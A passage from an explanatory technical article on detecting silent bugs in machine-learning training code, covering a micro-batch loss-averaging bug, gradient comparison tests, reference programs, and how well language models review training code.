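whole = gradient(model, batch, micro_batches=1)
split = gradient(model, batch, micro_batches=2)
assert distance(whole, split) < tolerance
```

In the earlier example, with micro-batches of 10 and 90 tokens, the whole batch has a loss of 2.2, but the faulty loop gives 3.0. The gradients differ too, so the test correctly fails. The test needs only a tiny model and two short texts of different lengths.

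More general rules would miss this bug, because every weight still changes after an update, copies on different GPUs still match, and the loss still falls. Someone has to think of the specific rule, or a tool has to learn it from programs that process the same batch both ways.

Comparing the program with a reference would also show where the bug is. The engineer trains on the whole batch in one program and on micro-batches in the other, then compares each step of the calculation. Both programs give the short text a mean loss of 4 and the long one a mean loss of 2. Their results first differ when they combine the two means, which points to the line that divides by the number of micro-batches.

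Unsloth's measurements give a rough version of Ekka's ratio. The faulty method moved the trained weights about 2.9 to 4.2 times as far from the full-batch weights as rounding did. The difference should be easier to see in the gradient of a single step, before rounding errors build up.

The comparison works only if the reference doesn't share the bug. Two training scripts that both relied on the faulty part of Transformers would have produced the same wrong results. Ekka uses Transformers as its reference, but this bug affected only training, so it wouldn't have changed Ekka's results. A widely used program is a reasonable reference, but it can still have bugs.

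### Language models as readers of training code

A language model can review training code before anyone runs it, which would save the cost of a failed run. One way to measure this ability is to give a model a scientific paper and its code and ask where they disagree. *SciCoQA* (2026) does this with real mismatches that people had reported on GitHub or in attempts to reproduce papers. The best model found fewer than half of them, and models had particular trouble when the paper left out a detail in the code.

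A mismatch between the code and the paper isn't always a bug, since the code may be right and the paper's description wrong, or the researchers may have improved the method after writing about it. Someone who relies on the paper would still want to know about the mismatch. The experiment by Fei and colleagues shows that such mismatches can be very common in AI-run research.

Many silent training bugs also don't contradict any paper. Few papers say how to average the loss over micro-batches, and none would mention which text a grader must not see. A team can help an AI reviewer by writing such rules down, for the same reason that comments in the code helped Claude in Zietsman's experiments. If the reviewer is told that reward code must never receive the model's reasoning, it can trace where that text goes. Without the rule, it might assume that the grader is supposed to read everything.

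There is little evidence on how often AI reviewers find unintentional mistakes in training code. Most reviewer benchmarks use ordinary software, and planted flaws are a poor substitute for natural ones.

Ekka suggests a more promising use of language models than asking them whether code is correct. Its agents match the parts of two programs and write the code that lines up their results, tedious work that people often do by hand. A numerical comparison then locates the fault. An agent's mistake can still make the comparison point to the wrong cause, but an engineer can check the suggested cause by fixing it and running the same prompts again.
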